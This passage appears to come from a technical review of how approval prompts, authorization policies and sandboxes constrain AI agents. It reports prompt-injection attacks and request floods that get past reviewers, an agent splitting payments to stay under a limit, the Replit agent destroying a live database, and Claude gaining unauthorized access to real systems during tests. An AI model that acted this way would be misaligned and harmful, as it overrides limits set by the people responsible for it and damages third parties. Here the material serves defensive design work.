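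The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the agent's description. Most of these refusals seem to result from a flaw in the test materials. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders might also have inflated the catch rate, but the models still caught 92% of the harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned the placeholders is counted as a miss.

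The agent's explanation can still mislead a reviewer who has the trusted card. In a replay of 609 combinations of user tasks and planted instructions, a simulated reviewer who believed whatever the agent wrote let 54% of attacks through, with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%, but made almost no difference for the language-model reviewers. People could resemble either kind of reviewer, so leaving the explanation off the card for payments seems safer.

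### A second device and floods of requests

ASU sends its card to the approver's phone. To measure the phone's effect, the researchers also showed the card on the computer where the agent runs. Attacks succeeded equally often on both devices in every replayed task and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and simulated reviewer.

The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants. With standing grants available, a fairly careful simulated reviewer let through no payments or messages to a changed recipient, down from 20%. A careless reviewer let through 70%, up from 30%, because a single careless approval also covered later calls.

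The second device, a phone, added no measurable protection in the experiments, but they never tested the situation it is meant for, in which the computer's display is compromised. Malicious software controlling the clerk's computer could alter a card shown there and press the button. The phone's passkey also provides a signature that outsiders can check. A firm that isn't worried about a compromised computer and doesn't need that signature could reasonably keep the trusted card and skip the phone.

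Flood limits only partly solved the problem. Without them, an agent that kept sending harmful requests always got one past a simulated reviewer who occasionally misses things. ASU allows one open card per session, limits how often the agent can ask, and locks it out after three refusals. With these limits, the flood still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The exact figures depend on the error rates the researchers assumed, but any such limit only reduces the number of harmful cards the reviewer sees, and the reviewer can still miss one of those that remain.

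### When the call is a shell command

A shell command is harder to check than a payment. A clerk can read all of a payment's few fields, but the effect of even a short command may not be clear from its text. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, studies this problem for coding agents and calls the goal *consent integrity*.

Weng's definition has four conditions. A trusted program must build the reviewer's view from the real action. The view must include every fact that matters for security, such as whether the action reads passwords or permanently deletes files. The agent must be unable to draw over the screen or answer for the user. No other action may run under that consent. These conditions amount to what Kodathala and colleagues call trusted rendering, agent independence and effect binding.

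No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng sets a weaker target for the second condition. A command that the software can't explain should appear as "uninspectable" and never as safe. Weng's prototype analyzes commands, describes them and checks the digest. It doesn't implement the protected screen or ensure that every action goes through the check, both of which the paper assumes.

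Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It passed 10.0% without warning, identified a specific danger in 30.5%, and marked 59.5% as uninspectable. On 28,798 everyday commands from a second catalogue, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable and prompted for approval on 95.9%.

The prototype therefore interrupted the user for nine out of ten misuses and for an even larger share of ordinary commands. The catalogues contain different programs, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but users can learn very little from a prompt about whether a command is dangerous. Given how people respond to constant prompts, a prompt rate of 87% could undo much of the benefit of an accurate display.

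Weng traces both figures to the list of programs that the prototype trusts. A longer list means fewer prompts and more silent passes. The catalogue of everyday commands covers more than 6,500 tools, far more than most projects use. A team that listed its own regular tools would probably see far fewer prompts, but Weng didn't measure that. The 10.0% also overstates the problem, because 85 of the 133 silent passes only wrote to temporary folders, and Weng counts 21 as true blind spots.

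### What a token can't see

Wang tested a different form of binding on the Claude Code experiments. The approval token is a keyed signature over seven fields: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry time. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs and checked which calls the token would have blocked.

| Departure from the grant | Runs without the token | Effect of the token |
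|---|---|---|
| A second agent used the main agent's grant | 18 of 19 | Stopped all of them |
| A later session used a rule that stood in for an earlier one | 20 of 20 | Stopped all of them |
| An approved test command read a file the rule doesn't name | 20 of 20 | No change |
| An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | Changed the outcome of one run |

The successes are nearly guaranteed, because the token checks the agent and the session, and Wang ties every grant to those two fields. Still, six additional live runs confirmed that the check works in a real session.

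The failures are more useful to anyone designing an approval system. The token compares recorded fields, and in the test-command and commit cases those fields were all correct. The token affected only one commit run, presumably the one with the longer command. In the others, the hook added the file outside the fields the token compares. A stronger signature wouldn't help, because nobody had forged or altered anything.

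A precondition could help with the commit. The intent would list the files to be saved and a digest of the hook, and the server would refuse the commit if either had changed. But someone has to know that the hook matters in order to include it. If nobody knows this, a dry run like Caper's or Zhang's is more likely to reveal the extra file.

Binding also covers only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases in which each step is acceptable but the combination isn't, and concludes that approving actions one by one can't reveal the problem. The ten payments of 480 euros would still go out, each with a valid and exactly bound approval. ASU's default settings count actions across calls and require a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, even if a standing grant exists. This brings the total to someone's attention,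 but that person could be the same clerk, so the firm's 500-euro limit also needs a rule about who may approve.

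## Authorization: whether this actor may cause this effect

Asking for another approval after 200 dollars helps only if the right person answers. The firm's policy determines who that is and whether the payment may go out, and authorization enforces that policy on every call.

### Policy first, then approval

An authorization decision depends on the principal, the agent, the action, the resource and the context. For invoice 118, the principal is the clerk, the agent is the accounts assistant, the action is a payment, and the resource is the firm's bank account. The context is whatever else the policy refers to, such as the amount, the supplier, or how much the firm has paid that supplier this month.

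AWS's guidance for customers who build agents, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, gives a health care example in which a clinician may reschedule appointments, but only for their own patients. Software can check this from the user's login token and the arguments of the tool call, without querying the model.

For each request, a policy can forbid it, permit it, or permit it only with an approval. The complete rule is:

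```
r = (principal, agent, action, resource, context)

run(r) = permitted(r)
         AND ( approval_required(r) is false
               OR there is an approval v with
                  valid(v, r) AND entitled(approver of v, r) )
```

*Valid* means that the approval passes the tests that tie it to one exact call, such as the digest, the expiry time and single use. *Entitled* means that the policy lets this approver decide on this request. Some payments need an approval, but an approval is never enough on its own, because the policy also has to permit the payment.

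AWS's policy engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it. This makes a ban easy to add, since nobody has to find and remove the conflicting permissions.

### Three payments

Suppose every payment needs approval, and the firm adds two rules to the clerk's 500-euro limit. The assistant may pay only suppliers in the firm's database. Nobody may pay a supplier within three days of a change to its bank account, because a changed account is a common sign of invoice fraud.

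| Payment | Does policy permit it? | Is the approval valid? | Is the approver entitled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves 480 euros | Yes, with approval | Yes | Yes | The server pays |
| The clerk approves 4,800 euros | Yes, with the manager's approval | Yes | No | The server asks the manager |
| The manager approves 4,800 euros a day after the supplier's account changed | No | Yes | Yes | The server refuses |

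A server that looked only for a genuine yes would make all three payments.

When the clerk approves a valid payment of 4,800 euros, the server should hold it and send it to the manager, because it exceeds the clerk's 500-euro limit. If the server only returned "over the 500-euro limit" to the model, the model might split the invoice into ten payments of 480 euros to finish the task. A running total for each supplier would prevent this, but the manager would also have to review more legitimate payments.

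The refusal of the manager's payment is harder to accept, because she has more authority than the clerk and may have phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account. But the three-day rule exists for requests that have already convinced someone. If the manager could override it by pressing "approve", it would not protect the firm from a fraudster who had fooled her. She can wait, or ask whoever is responsible for the rule to make an exception. An exception changes the policy, so the firm should require someone other than the manager to make it.

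### Who may approve

Whether someone may approve a request depends on the request as well as on their job. Many firms separate duties, so nobody can both request and approve the same large payment. This guards against fraud and honest mistakes, because someone who has already decided to pay an invoice is not well placed to question it.

An agent can make one person's request and approval look like they came from two people. If the finance manager asks the assistant to pay 4,800 euros and then approves the payment it proposes, the log contains a request from the assistant and an approval from the manager, although the manager made both decisions. The server therefore has to compare the approver with the principal behind the agent. If they are the same person, it should ask someone else for approval.

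The same applies where a policy requires two approvers, as UT Austin recommends for destructive actions. A second account or agent belonging to the same person doesn't add a second judgment. Entitlements also change, so the server should check the manager's entitlement just before it pays, in case she has left the firm while her approved payment was waiting.

The firm can reasonably let the clerk both request and approve a 480-euro payment, because a second person's time may cost more than the occasional mistake.

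### The Replit freeze

Authorization doesn't work if the policy exists only as an instruction to the model, as the Replit freeze of July 2025 did. According to UT Austin's slides, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which sent a destructive change straight to the live database. The database accepted it because the agent's credential was valid.

Enforcing the freeze required taking away the agent's permission to change the live database. The same command would then have failed with a permission error, whatever the agent had understood or intended. The agent could have continued working on a test database with its own credential.

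An approval prompt alone might not have prevented the loss. Developers can run such a command many times during an ordinary project, and its text doesn't show which database it will reach. A user used to approving it on the test system could easily have approved it on the production database too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible, and that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. This is a better response than a more forceful instruction because it changes what the agent can do.

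According to AWS, the authorization check has to run outside the model and before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at the call, because someone can manipulate a prompt through its wording or through planted text.

### Where to put the check

A policy also has to take its facts from sources that the model and the client can't alter. Suppose the firm waives the three-day rule for urgent payments, and the assistant fills in the "urgent" field. The model can then decide whether the rule applies, even though the rule is in code. The server should take the user's role from the login, the supplier's account from the firm's database, and the time from its own clock.

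Surapani and colleagues illustrate the choice of enforcement point with an invented case. A user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, then tries to look up the salary and send the email. The runtime refuses both calls because the task permits only reading the calendar and the arguments came from untrusted text.

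Neither refusal requires software to recognize the sentence as an attack, which is an advantage because attackers can reword a sentence indefinitely. But whether the email is stopped also depends on where the check runs.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Where the arguments came from, unless the runtime supplies that, and calls made by another route |
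| Around the email tool | The recipient | Whether the user asked for this email |
| At the gateway to the email service | The access token and the recipient | The task, so it has to block all outside email or allow this one |
| In the runtime, with a record of where each text came from | The task and the influence of the invitation | Calls that bypass the runtime |

Checks near the model can use more information about the task, and checks near the resource are harder to avoid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several. For the accounts assistant, the spending rules belong on the server that holds the bank credential, because that server has all the information needed to apply them and every payment has to pass through it. The runtime is the better place to check whether a payment was part of the clerk's request.

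In the latest revision of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, each request names its tool in a header. A gateway can therefore authorize requests without reading their contents, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that checks only the header can block an agent from using the payment tool, but it can't enforce a 500-euro limit, because payments of 480 and 4,800 euros use the same tool name.

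### The confused deputy

An accounts server that pays 4,800 euros just because the clerk asked is a *confused deputy*, and so is an agent that follows planted instructions. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article.

Hardy's deputy was a compiler that let users give the name of a file for its debugging output. It also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

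Hardy proposed using *capabilities*, unforgeable references that each identify a resource and let the holder use it in a certain way. The user would have to hand the compiler a capability to write to a file instead of typing the file's name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so couldn't have passed one on. The compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics.

A name differs from a capability because anyone can guess or copy a name. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) applies this distinction to the identifiers that servers give to things such as shopping baskets. For servers where users log in, it calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises checking the caller's permission each time the server receives one. If a server has no login, the identifier is the only protection, so *Tools* recommends making it hard to guess and letting it expire.

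Agents can be confused deputies in two ways, each needing a different fix. In the 4,800-euro case, the clerk lacks authority. The server can solve this by checking the clerk's permissions as well as its own, if it receives the clerk's identity. AWS lists failing to pass on that identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

Checking the user's identity doesn't help when the instruction comes from planted text. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. If the user was allowed to make payments, a check of the user's permissions would succeed, even though the request came from the message's writer, who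 had no authority and whom no login identifies.

A capability can stop this payment because it is granted for a specific task. For the summary, the agent would receive only a capability to read the inbox, so neither it nor the sub-agent could pay anyone. When the clerk later asks the agent to pay invoice 118, the server could issue a capability for one payment of up to 480 euros to that supplier.

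The protection depends on which capability is chosen. A capability that covers a whole email service still lets an agent write to anybody, and one for paying invoice 118 still works if the invoice is fraudulent. Someone also has to translate the clerk's request into capabilities, and if a model does this, planted text could mislead it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the approach from the user through to the tool, so its benefits for agents are still mostly theoretical.

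### How agents get their authority

The easiest way to give an agent authority is to run it in the user's account. It can then do everything the user can, most of which has nothing to do with the task. A company can instead give the agent its own account, which makes its actions easier to identify. But that account needs enough permissions to serve every user, so it often has more than any single user has.

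*OAuth* is a widely used standard for giving an application part of a user's access without giving it their password. The user logs in to an authorization server, which issues the application an *access token*. The token carries *scopes*, which are short labels, such as "files.read", for the kinds of action it permits. Surapani and colleagues point out that, for an agent, scopes leave out details such as the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients and when the task is finished. A scope for payments would also not distinguish a payment of 480 euros from one of 4,800 euros.

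*Rich Authorization Requests*, an extension to OAuth that the internet standards body publishes as RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured description. For invoice 118, a simplified request might contain:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00" },
  "creditorName": "supplier S-207",
  "creditorAccount": "account A"
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to the clerk and issue a token limited to them. A bank that receives the token can refuse a payment with a different amount or account. This works for payments because banks already agree on what an amount and an account are. As Surapani and colleagues note, most agent tasks have no such shared vocabulary, and no standard defines how to translate a user's words into one. For example, a server could not enforce "Pay the undisputed invoices due by Friday" without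 an agreed meaning for "undisputed".

Authority can also spread when an agent hands work to other agents. A sub-agent should receive less authority than the agent that created it. Security researchers call this reduction *attenuation*, and some token formats support it directly. The holder of a macaroon, for example, can add restrictions such as a single recipient or an earlier expiry before passing it on, and the next holder can't remove them.

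In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of 1,500 dollars. The main agent delegates the booking to a sub-agent, which finds a fare of 847 dollars. The sub-agent should be able to spend up to 1,500 dollars on that trip and nothing on any other, and it should lose this authority if the user cancels. The researchers found no standard mechanism for recording this delegation and withdrawing it partway through the task. A developer can build one inside a single system, but an airline's payment service wouldn't be able to interpret the delegation.

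Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to fill this gap for purchases. The version Google introduced in September 2025 uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has agreed to buy. A cart mandate is close to an approval of one exact action, since it covers a specific basket at a specific price and suits a user who is present to check it. An intent mandate is a standing grant with limits. The user sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, so the agent can buy later when the user is away.

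A mandate gives a merchant good evidence that the user agreed, but not that the user's employer did. The employer would still have to check the user's limit before letting the payment proceed.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional in the protocol, whose current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the document's OAuth rules if they support authorization. Servers that run as local programs should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment, so they can easily end up with whatever access the user has there.

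When a server follows the rules, the client must send its token with every request, and the server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it. The server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass tokens on. A token that the clerk obtained for a calendar server therefore can't be used to access the accounts server, and the accounts server can't forward the clerk's token to a bank. These rules remove some of the easiest ways to create a confused deputy.

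The protocol also lets an agent start with few permissions. Suppose the assistant has a token for reading invoices and tries to pay one. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the authorization server for a new token, usually after the user consents. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a partial form of granting authority only when an agent needs it.

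The new token is broader than the old one, though. Under the specification, clients should request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so that other operations keep working. After paying one invoice, the assistant could therefore still hold its payment scope while it reads the next supplier's email. Surapani and colleagues instead recommend that an agent which has just read untrusted content should need fresh authorization before it changes anything. A developer who wants this has to add it, for example by discarding the broader token after each payment.

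The rules on user consent are weaker. According to the specification's section on tools, there "should" always be a person who can deny a tool call, and clients "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. In standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving the user.

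In its overview of the previous revision, the Model Context Protocol project takes a firmer position on consent, requiring the application to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool. A draft from mid-July 2026 still contained the project's consent principles. But the project acknowledges in the overview that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

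The basic tool-call request contains the tool's name, its arguments and some information about the client, but no proof that anyone approved the call. The server therefore can't determine whether a person read an approval prompt or the client skipped it.

The July revision gives servers a standard way to respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted in the release announcement, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. This helps guard against a model's mistakes, but an untrusted client can still answer for the user.

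Consent to scopes can be more reliable, because the user gives it on the authorization server's own page, but a server still has to check what the user consented to. The protocol's security guidance describes a server that connects several clients to an outside service. The outside service finds a cookie from the user's earlier consent and skips its consent page, even though the request now comes from a different client, which may belong to an attacker. To prevent this, the server in the middle has to obtain the user's consent separately for each client.

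### How three designs measure up

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents and use them to rate three designs: tools that use the Model Context Protocol with OAuth inside one organization, Amazon's managed Bedrock Agents platform, and an agent that delegates work to an agent at another organization.

| Requirement | Meaning for the accounts assistant | Protocol with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organizations |
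|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The firm can trace a payment to the person behind it | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | A record defines what that person handed over | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | A sub-agent never gets more authority than it was delegated from | None | None | None |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what the agent can learn by combining sources | None | None | None |
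| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | Something outside the model checks each call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant audit | The agent can't rewrite the record | Partial | Substantial | None |

The last column is the least informative because the researchers found no documented system of that kind and assembled one from descriptions of protocols. The column shows how little two organizations share by default, but two that agreed on common tokens and logs would do better.

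Some other ratings also need care. The first design's "substantial" runtime enforcement means that the server checks the token and its scopes on each request. That check wouldn't distinguish 480 from 4,800 euros, and the researchers write elsewhere that the protocol's authorization rules don't address runtime enforcement. They give the first design only partial credit for attributability because the token doesn't identify the human sponsor. That seems too harsh for a single organization, since AWS describes policies that read a user's ID and role from the token. The criticism is fairer for longer chains, where a later service may receive only an agent's credential.

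AWS's policy engine, part of a separate product for connecting agents to tools, can also check a tool's arguments. A firm could therefore write its 500-euro limit as a policy that uses both the clerk's role and the amount. AWS is describing its own product, but customers can easily test this documented feature.

The paper also rates ten families of mechanisms, from OAuth to sandboxes, against the same requirements. Of the 70 combinations, 43 are rated "none", meaning that the raters found no coverage in the literature they reviewed. Only two are rated complete, each within a narrow purpose: sandboxes for enforcing limits on the host computer, and capabilities for attenuation. A family of signed tokens that restrict and record authority at every step covers five requirements substantially, more than any other family, but the evidence for it consists of designs and prototypes. Two of the paper's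 authors made the ratings and initially disagreed on nine.

No family provides more than partial coverage of aggregation bounds. An assistant that may read calendars, emails and contact lists can combine them to infer things that none of the sources contains, and no check on a single call will detect this. A server can cap spending across many small payments by keeping a running total, but there is no comparable way to total what an agent has inferred.

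### Tasks the policy didn't foresee

Authorization policies are hard to write because people use agents for tasks nobody planned. A policy can list suppliers and limits, but not every reasonable request a clerk might make. If the firm permits only what it foresaw, the assistant will refuse legitimate work, but if it grants broad permissions to avoid this, the policy won't protect much.

The objection is right about policies that can only permit or forbid. A policy that can also require approval doesn't need to foresee each case. Suppose a new supplier wants a deposit of 600 euros before starting work. No rule covers deposits, but the firm can have a general rule that any payment to a new supplier needs approval from the finance manager, who can approve up to 5,000 euros. She decides this case on its merits. The policy only has to set who decides and how much a wrong decision could cost.

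Surapani and colleagues use approval in a similar way at the end of their calendar example. After the runtime refuses the email, the user can review the refusal and confirm it, narrow the request, or allow the email once. This is consistent with the rule that approval can't override a ban, because the refusal was based on the user's own request, which covered only a summary. Users can extend their own request but not what their employer lets them do, so if the company prohibits sending salary data outside, the server should refuse the email even after the user allows it.

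The reply depends on reviewers, who often miss things, as Anthropic's tester study showed. The upper limit should therefore be a loss the firm could bear if the manager approved the wrong payment, because she probably will sooner or later. The policy should forbid the assistant from taking any action where no mistake is tolerable, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts.

If the manager approves a 600-euro deposit as an exception every week and never refuses one, the firm probably needs a rule for deposits. AWS recommends first running a new policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, so that the firm can check those decisions against real requests before enforcing it. The policy blocks nothing during this trial, so somebody has to remember to turn on enforcement afterward.

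## Sandboxes: what the environment makes possible

A spending policy applies only to payments that reach the server enforcing it. Suppose the accounts assistant can also write and run small programs, for instance to extract figures from a supplier's spreadsheet. If one of those programs finds an old bank password in a folder and contacts the bank directly, nothing enforces the clerk's 500-euro limit. A sandbox can prevent this by running the program where it can't open the folder or connect to the bank, so the assistant can pay only through the server that applies the limit.

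A sandbox works the same way whatever the model intends, because nobody has to judge each proposed action. Anthropic describes this as supervising what an agent can do instead of what it does. The company's engineers have put more effort into sandboxing than into any other safeguard for agents, and many of their most surprising security failures also occurred there.

### Files, processes, networks and credentials

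A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system can block the attempt. On a Mac, Codex relies on this through Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap, which starts a program with a restricted view of the computer's files, with seccomp, which limits the requests the program can make to the kernel. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to a newer version of these controls, Codex won't run a command if the computer can't enforce the chosen policy.

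In that newer version, each file rule grants reading, grants writing or denies both. A rule for a specific path overrides a rule for the folder around it, and if two rules name the same path, a denial takes precedence. A programmer can let Codex edit a whole project but hide every file ending in ".env", where projects often keep passwords. Codex also makes a few folders inside the project read-only by default, including the one that holds its own settings and the one that holds git's history and hooks. With this default, a sandboxed command can't loosen the agent's settings or install a new hook, but git also can't save a commit from inside the sandbox.

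The limits apply to programs the agent starts as well as to its own file edits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, when Codex runs git, a package manager or a test runner, that program runs under the same limits.

Codex turns off network access for local commands by default. If a user turns it on, a proxy can restrict traffic to a list of permitted domains, but the proxy is a separate setting. It doesn't grant network access by itself, so a programmer who wants commands to reach only one website needs both settings. Turning on network access without the proxy lets commands connect to anything on the internet.

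Credentials are best kept out of the environment. Codex's cloud version runs a setup phase that can use secrets and the network to install software, then removes the secrets before the agent starts work. The agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's reason for this kind of design: credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it. This holds whether a user, an attacker or an inventive model would have caused the leak.

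The barrier's strength also depends on what the program shares with the host computer. Programs in a container have their own file system but usually share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host.

### Two settings in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has one setting, the sandbox mode, for what a command can do and another, the approval policy, for when the agent must ask.

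Codex has three common sandbox modes. In "read-only", it can inspect files. In "workspace-write", it can also edit files and run routine commands within the project and temporary folders. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the sandbox. The approval policy sets when Codex asks for permission. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

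A project's tests can usually run inside the workspace-write boundary, but downloading a new package requires crossing it. The table shows what happens to each kind of command. OpenAI describes six of the nine combinations. The entries marked "inferred" follow from its definitions of the two settings.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | A command that stays inside | A command that must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
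| Read-only | Untrusted | Known-safe reading runs; Codex asks about anything else | Codex asks |
| Read-only | On-request | Codex reads files without asking | Codex asks before edits, other commands or network access |
| Read-only | Never | Codex reads files without asking | Fails without a prompt |
| Workspace-write | Untrusted | Edits and trusted commands run; Codex asks about other commands | Codex asks |
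| Workspace-write | On-request | Runs | Codex asks |
| Workspace-write | Never | Runs (inferred) | Fails without a prompt (inferred) |
| Full access | Untrusted | Trusted commands run; Codex asks about the rest (inferred) | No boundary to cross |
| Full access | On-request | Runs (inferred) | No boundary to cross |
| Full access | Never | Runs | No boundary to cross |

How often an agent asks for approval is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. In read-only mode with approvals set to "never", Codex doesn't ask for approval, but its commands can't change files. With full access and the "untrusted" policy, it asks often, but an approved command can do anything the user's account can do.

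In the middle case, workspace-write with "never", the agent works without supervision, and anything that needs the network or another folder fails. The agent could still ruin the project, which it has permission to edit. OpenAI recommends working under version control, which lets a programmer restore earlier versions. By default, Codex suggests read-only mode for folders without version control.

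OpenAI is developing named permission profiles to replace the older sandbox modes. The profiles were still in beta in mid-2026, and their three built-in levels closely match the modes in the table.

### What approving a crossing changes

When a command can't run inside the sandbox, Codex can ask the user to approve it, or an automated reviewer can decide instead. The user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff use Codex. There are also longer-lasting ways to avoid approval prompts.

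| Decision | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | This action may cross the boundary | This action |
| Approve the type of action | Similar actions may cross without a new prompt | The session |
| Write a rule for a command | Commands that start with the same words may run outside the sandbox | Until someone removes the rule |
| Add a folder or a domain to the boundary | Every sandboxed command can reach it | Until someone changes the configuration |

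Exempting a command from the sandbox and adding an allowed domain are easy to confuse. An exemption removes the sandbox's protection against that kind of command, while a new domain lets every command reach that site but leaves all the other limits in place. If a project downloads packages from one site every day, adding that site is probably safer than running the package manager outside the sandbox, because the manager also runs scripts that come with the packages.

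OpenAI uses such rules to let its own engineers' agents run certain commands outside the sandbox without asking for approval, such as viewing proposed code changes or inspecting the company's computing clusters. These commands are reasonable candidates because they only read information, but an inspection command can still display secrets if the engineer's account has access to them.

An administrator can also decide which boundaries users may choose. OpenAI allows its own staff only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and an engineer who is tired of approval prompts can't override this to turn off the sandbox.

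### Mistaken approvals and unseen processes

A sandbox can limit the damage when a reviewer approves the wrong thing, as long as the approval doesn't also remove the sandbox. Suppose a programmer approves a test command without noticing that someone has changed the test script to delete files and upload passwords. If the command runs in a sandbox without network access, it may delete files in the project, but it can't touch the programmer's other folders or send anything out. Approving the command to run outside the sandbox would remove those protections.

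OpenAI's guide to permission profiles lists actions approved to run outside the sandbox as something a profile doesn't govern. Requests to approve such actions therefore deserve more care than prompts for ordinary commands. A second boundary around the sandbox, such as a container that holds the agent and nothing else of value, would still limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

The sandbox also covers processes that no reviewer saw. A test runner may start dozens of programs, too many to approve one by one, but they all inherit the sandbox's limits.

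A sandbox restricts a process only while it runs, but the files the process wrote remain. OpenAI warns that a later tool or user may run those files outside the sandbox, and it advises treating scripts, build steps and shell startup files as sensitive. For example, an agent without network access could add a line to a project's build script. When a colleague runs the build in an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the colleague's access. Someone has to review such changes before they leave the sandbox.

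### What a sandbox can't decide

If the accounts assistant's environment contains the bank's address and a working credential, the sandbox cannot distinguish a wrong payment from a right one. OpenAI similarly says that its domain rules control where traffic can go but don't establish that a permitted destination is trustworthy.

A proxy that holds the credential has the same problem unless it checks each payment against the clerk's limit. It would then be enforcing an authorization policy, which requires the clerk's identity and the firm's rules.

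A permitted connection can also carry information out. An agent that can read a confidential file and upload to a large code-hosting site might put the file in a stranger's project there. A rule that names only the site can't distinguish this from a legitimate upload. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted outgoing connections.

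The firm with invoice 118 should therefore put only the invoices and a connection to the accounts server in the environment where the assistant runs code, and have that server accept or reject each payment. A wrong payment within the clerk's limit can still go out.

### Whether the prompt is the whole boundary

A sandbox can restrict an agent even when approval prompts don't. Under Codex's default settings, a user could approve every edit and command inside the workspace without reading it, and Codex would still have no network access and couldn't write elsewhere. In the read-only mode without prompts, the sandbox still restricts Codex, even though there is nothing to approve. Users can easily overlook this protection because they see approval prompts all day and rarely see a sandbox.

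The claim is nearly right for an agent that has full access to a programmer's computer and asks before each risky command. The user's own account still has limits, and outside services can still refuse requests, but if the user carelessly approves a command, the agent can do almost anything the programmer could. Claude Code comes close to this setup when it runs without its sandbox. Anthropic presents the sandbox as one way for users to avoid constant prompts, so how much harm the prompts have to prevent depends on whether the user has turned the sandbox on.

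Remote tools are harder to sandbox. OpenAI's permission profiles govern commands on the user's machine, while app connectors, browser control and servers that use the Model Context Protocol have separate controls. Codex always asks for approval before calling a remote tool whose description marks it as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer to label it honestly.

A payment tool usually runs on a remote server, so a sandbox on the clerk's computer doesn't restrict the payment. If the server pays whenever Codex calls it, only the prompt could stop a wrong payment. At a well-designed firm, the prompt isn't the only safeguard because the server does its own authorization check.

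### The cost of configuration

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For instance, a programmer who starts using a new database has to work out which address and files it needs before the agent can use it.

Getting a sandbox to start can also take work. Codex users on Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, may have to install and load an extra security profile by hand. Inside a Docker container, the sandbox may not work if the container blocks the system features it needs. OpenAI then advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex inside it with "danger-full-access". The container still confines the agent despite the setting's name, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including the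 user's Codex credentials.

Anthropic listed these drawbacks when it introduced auto mode, which it offers as a lower-maintenance alternative, so it had a reason to emphasize them. OpenAI instead emphasizes that routine work inside a boundary needs no approval. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on how often the work changes. The accounts assistant uses the same few services every week, so the firm can configure them once. A researcher who tries new software every day will constantly run into the sandbox's limits and may be tempted to remove them.

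Willison says that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, so he finds it hard to know how far to trust them. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show that the companies running a sandbox can also be wrong about what it prevents.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and Claude did have internet access.

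Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The incidents began in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

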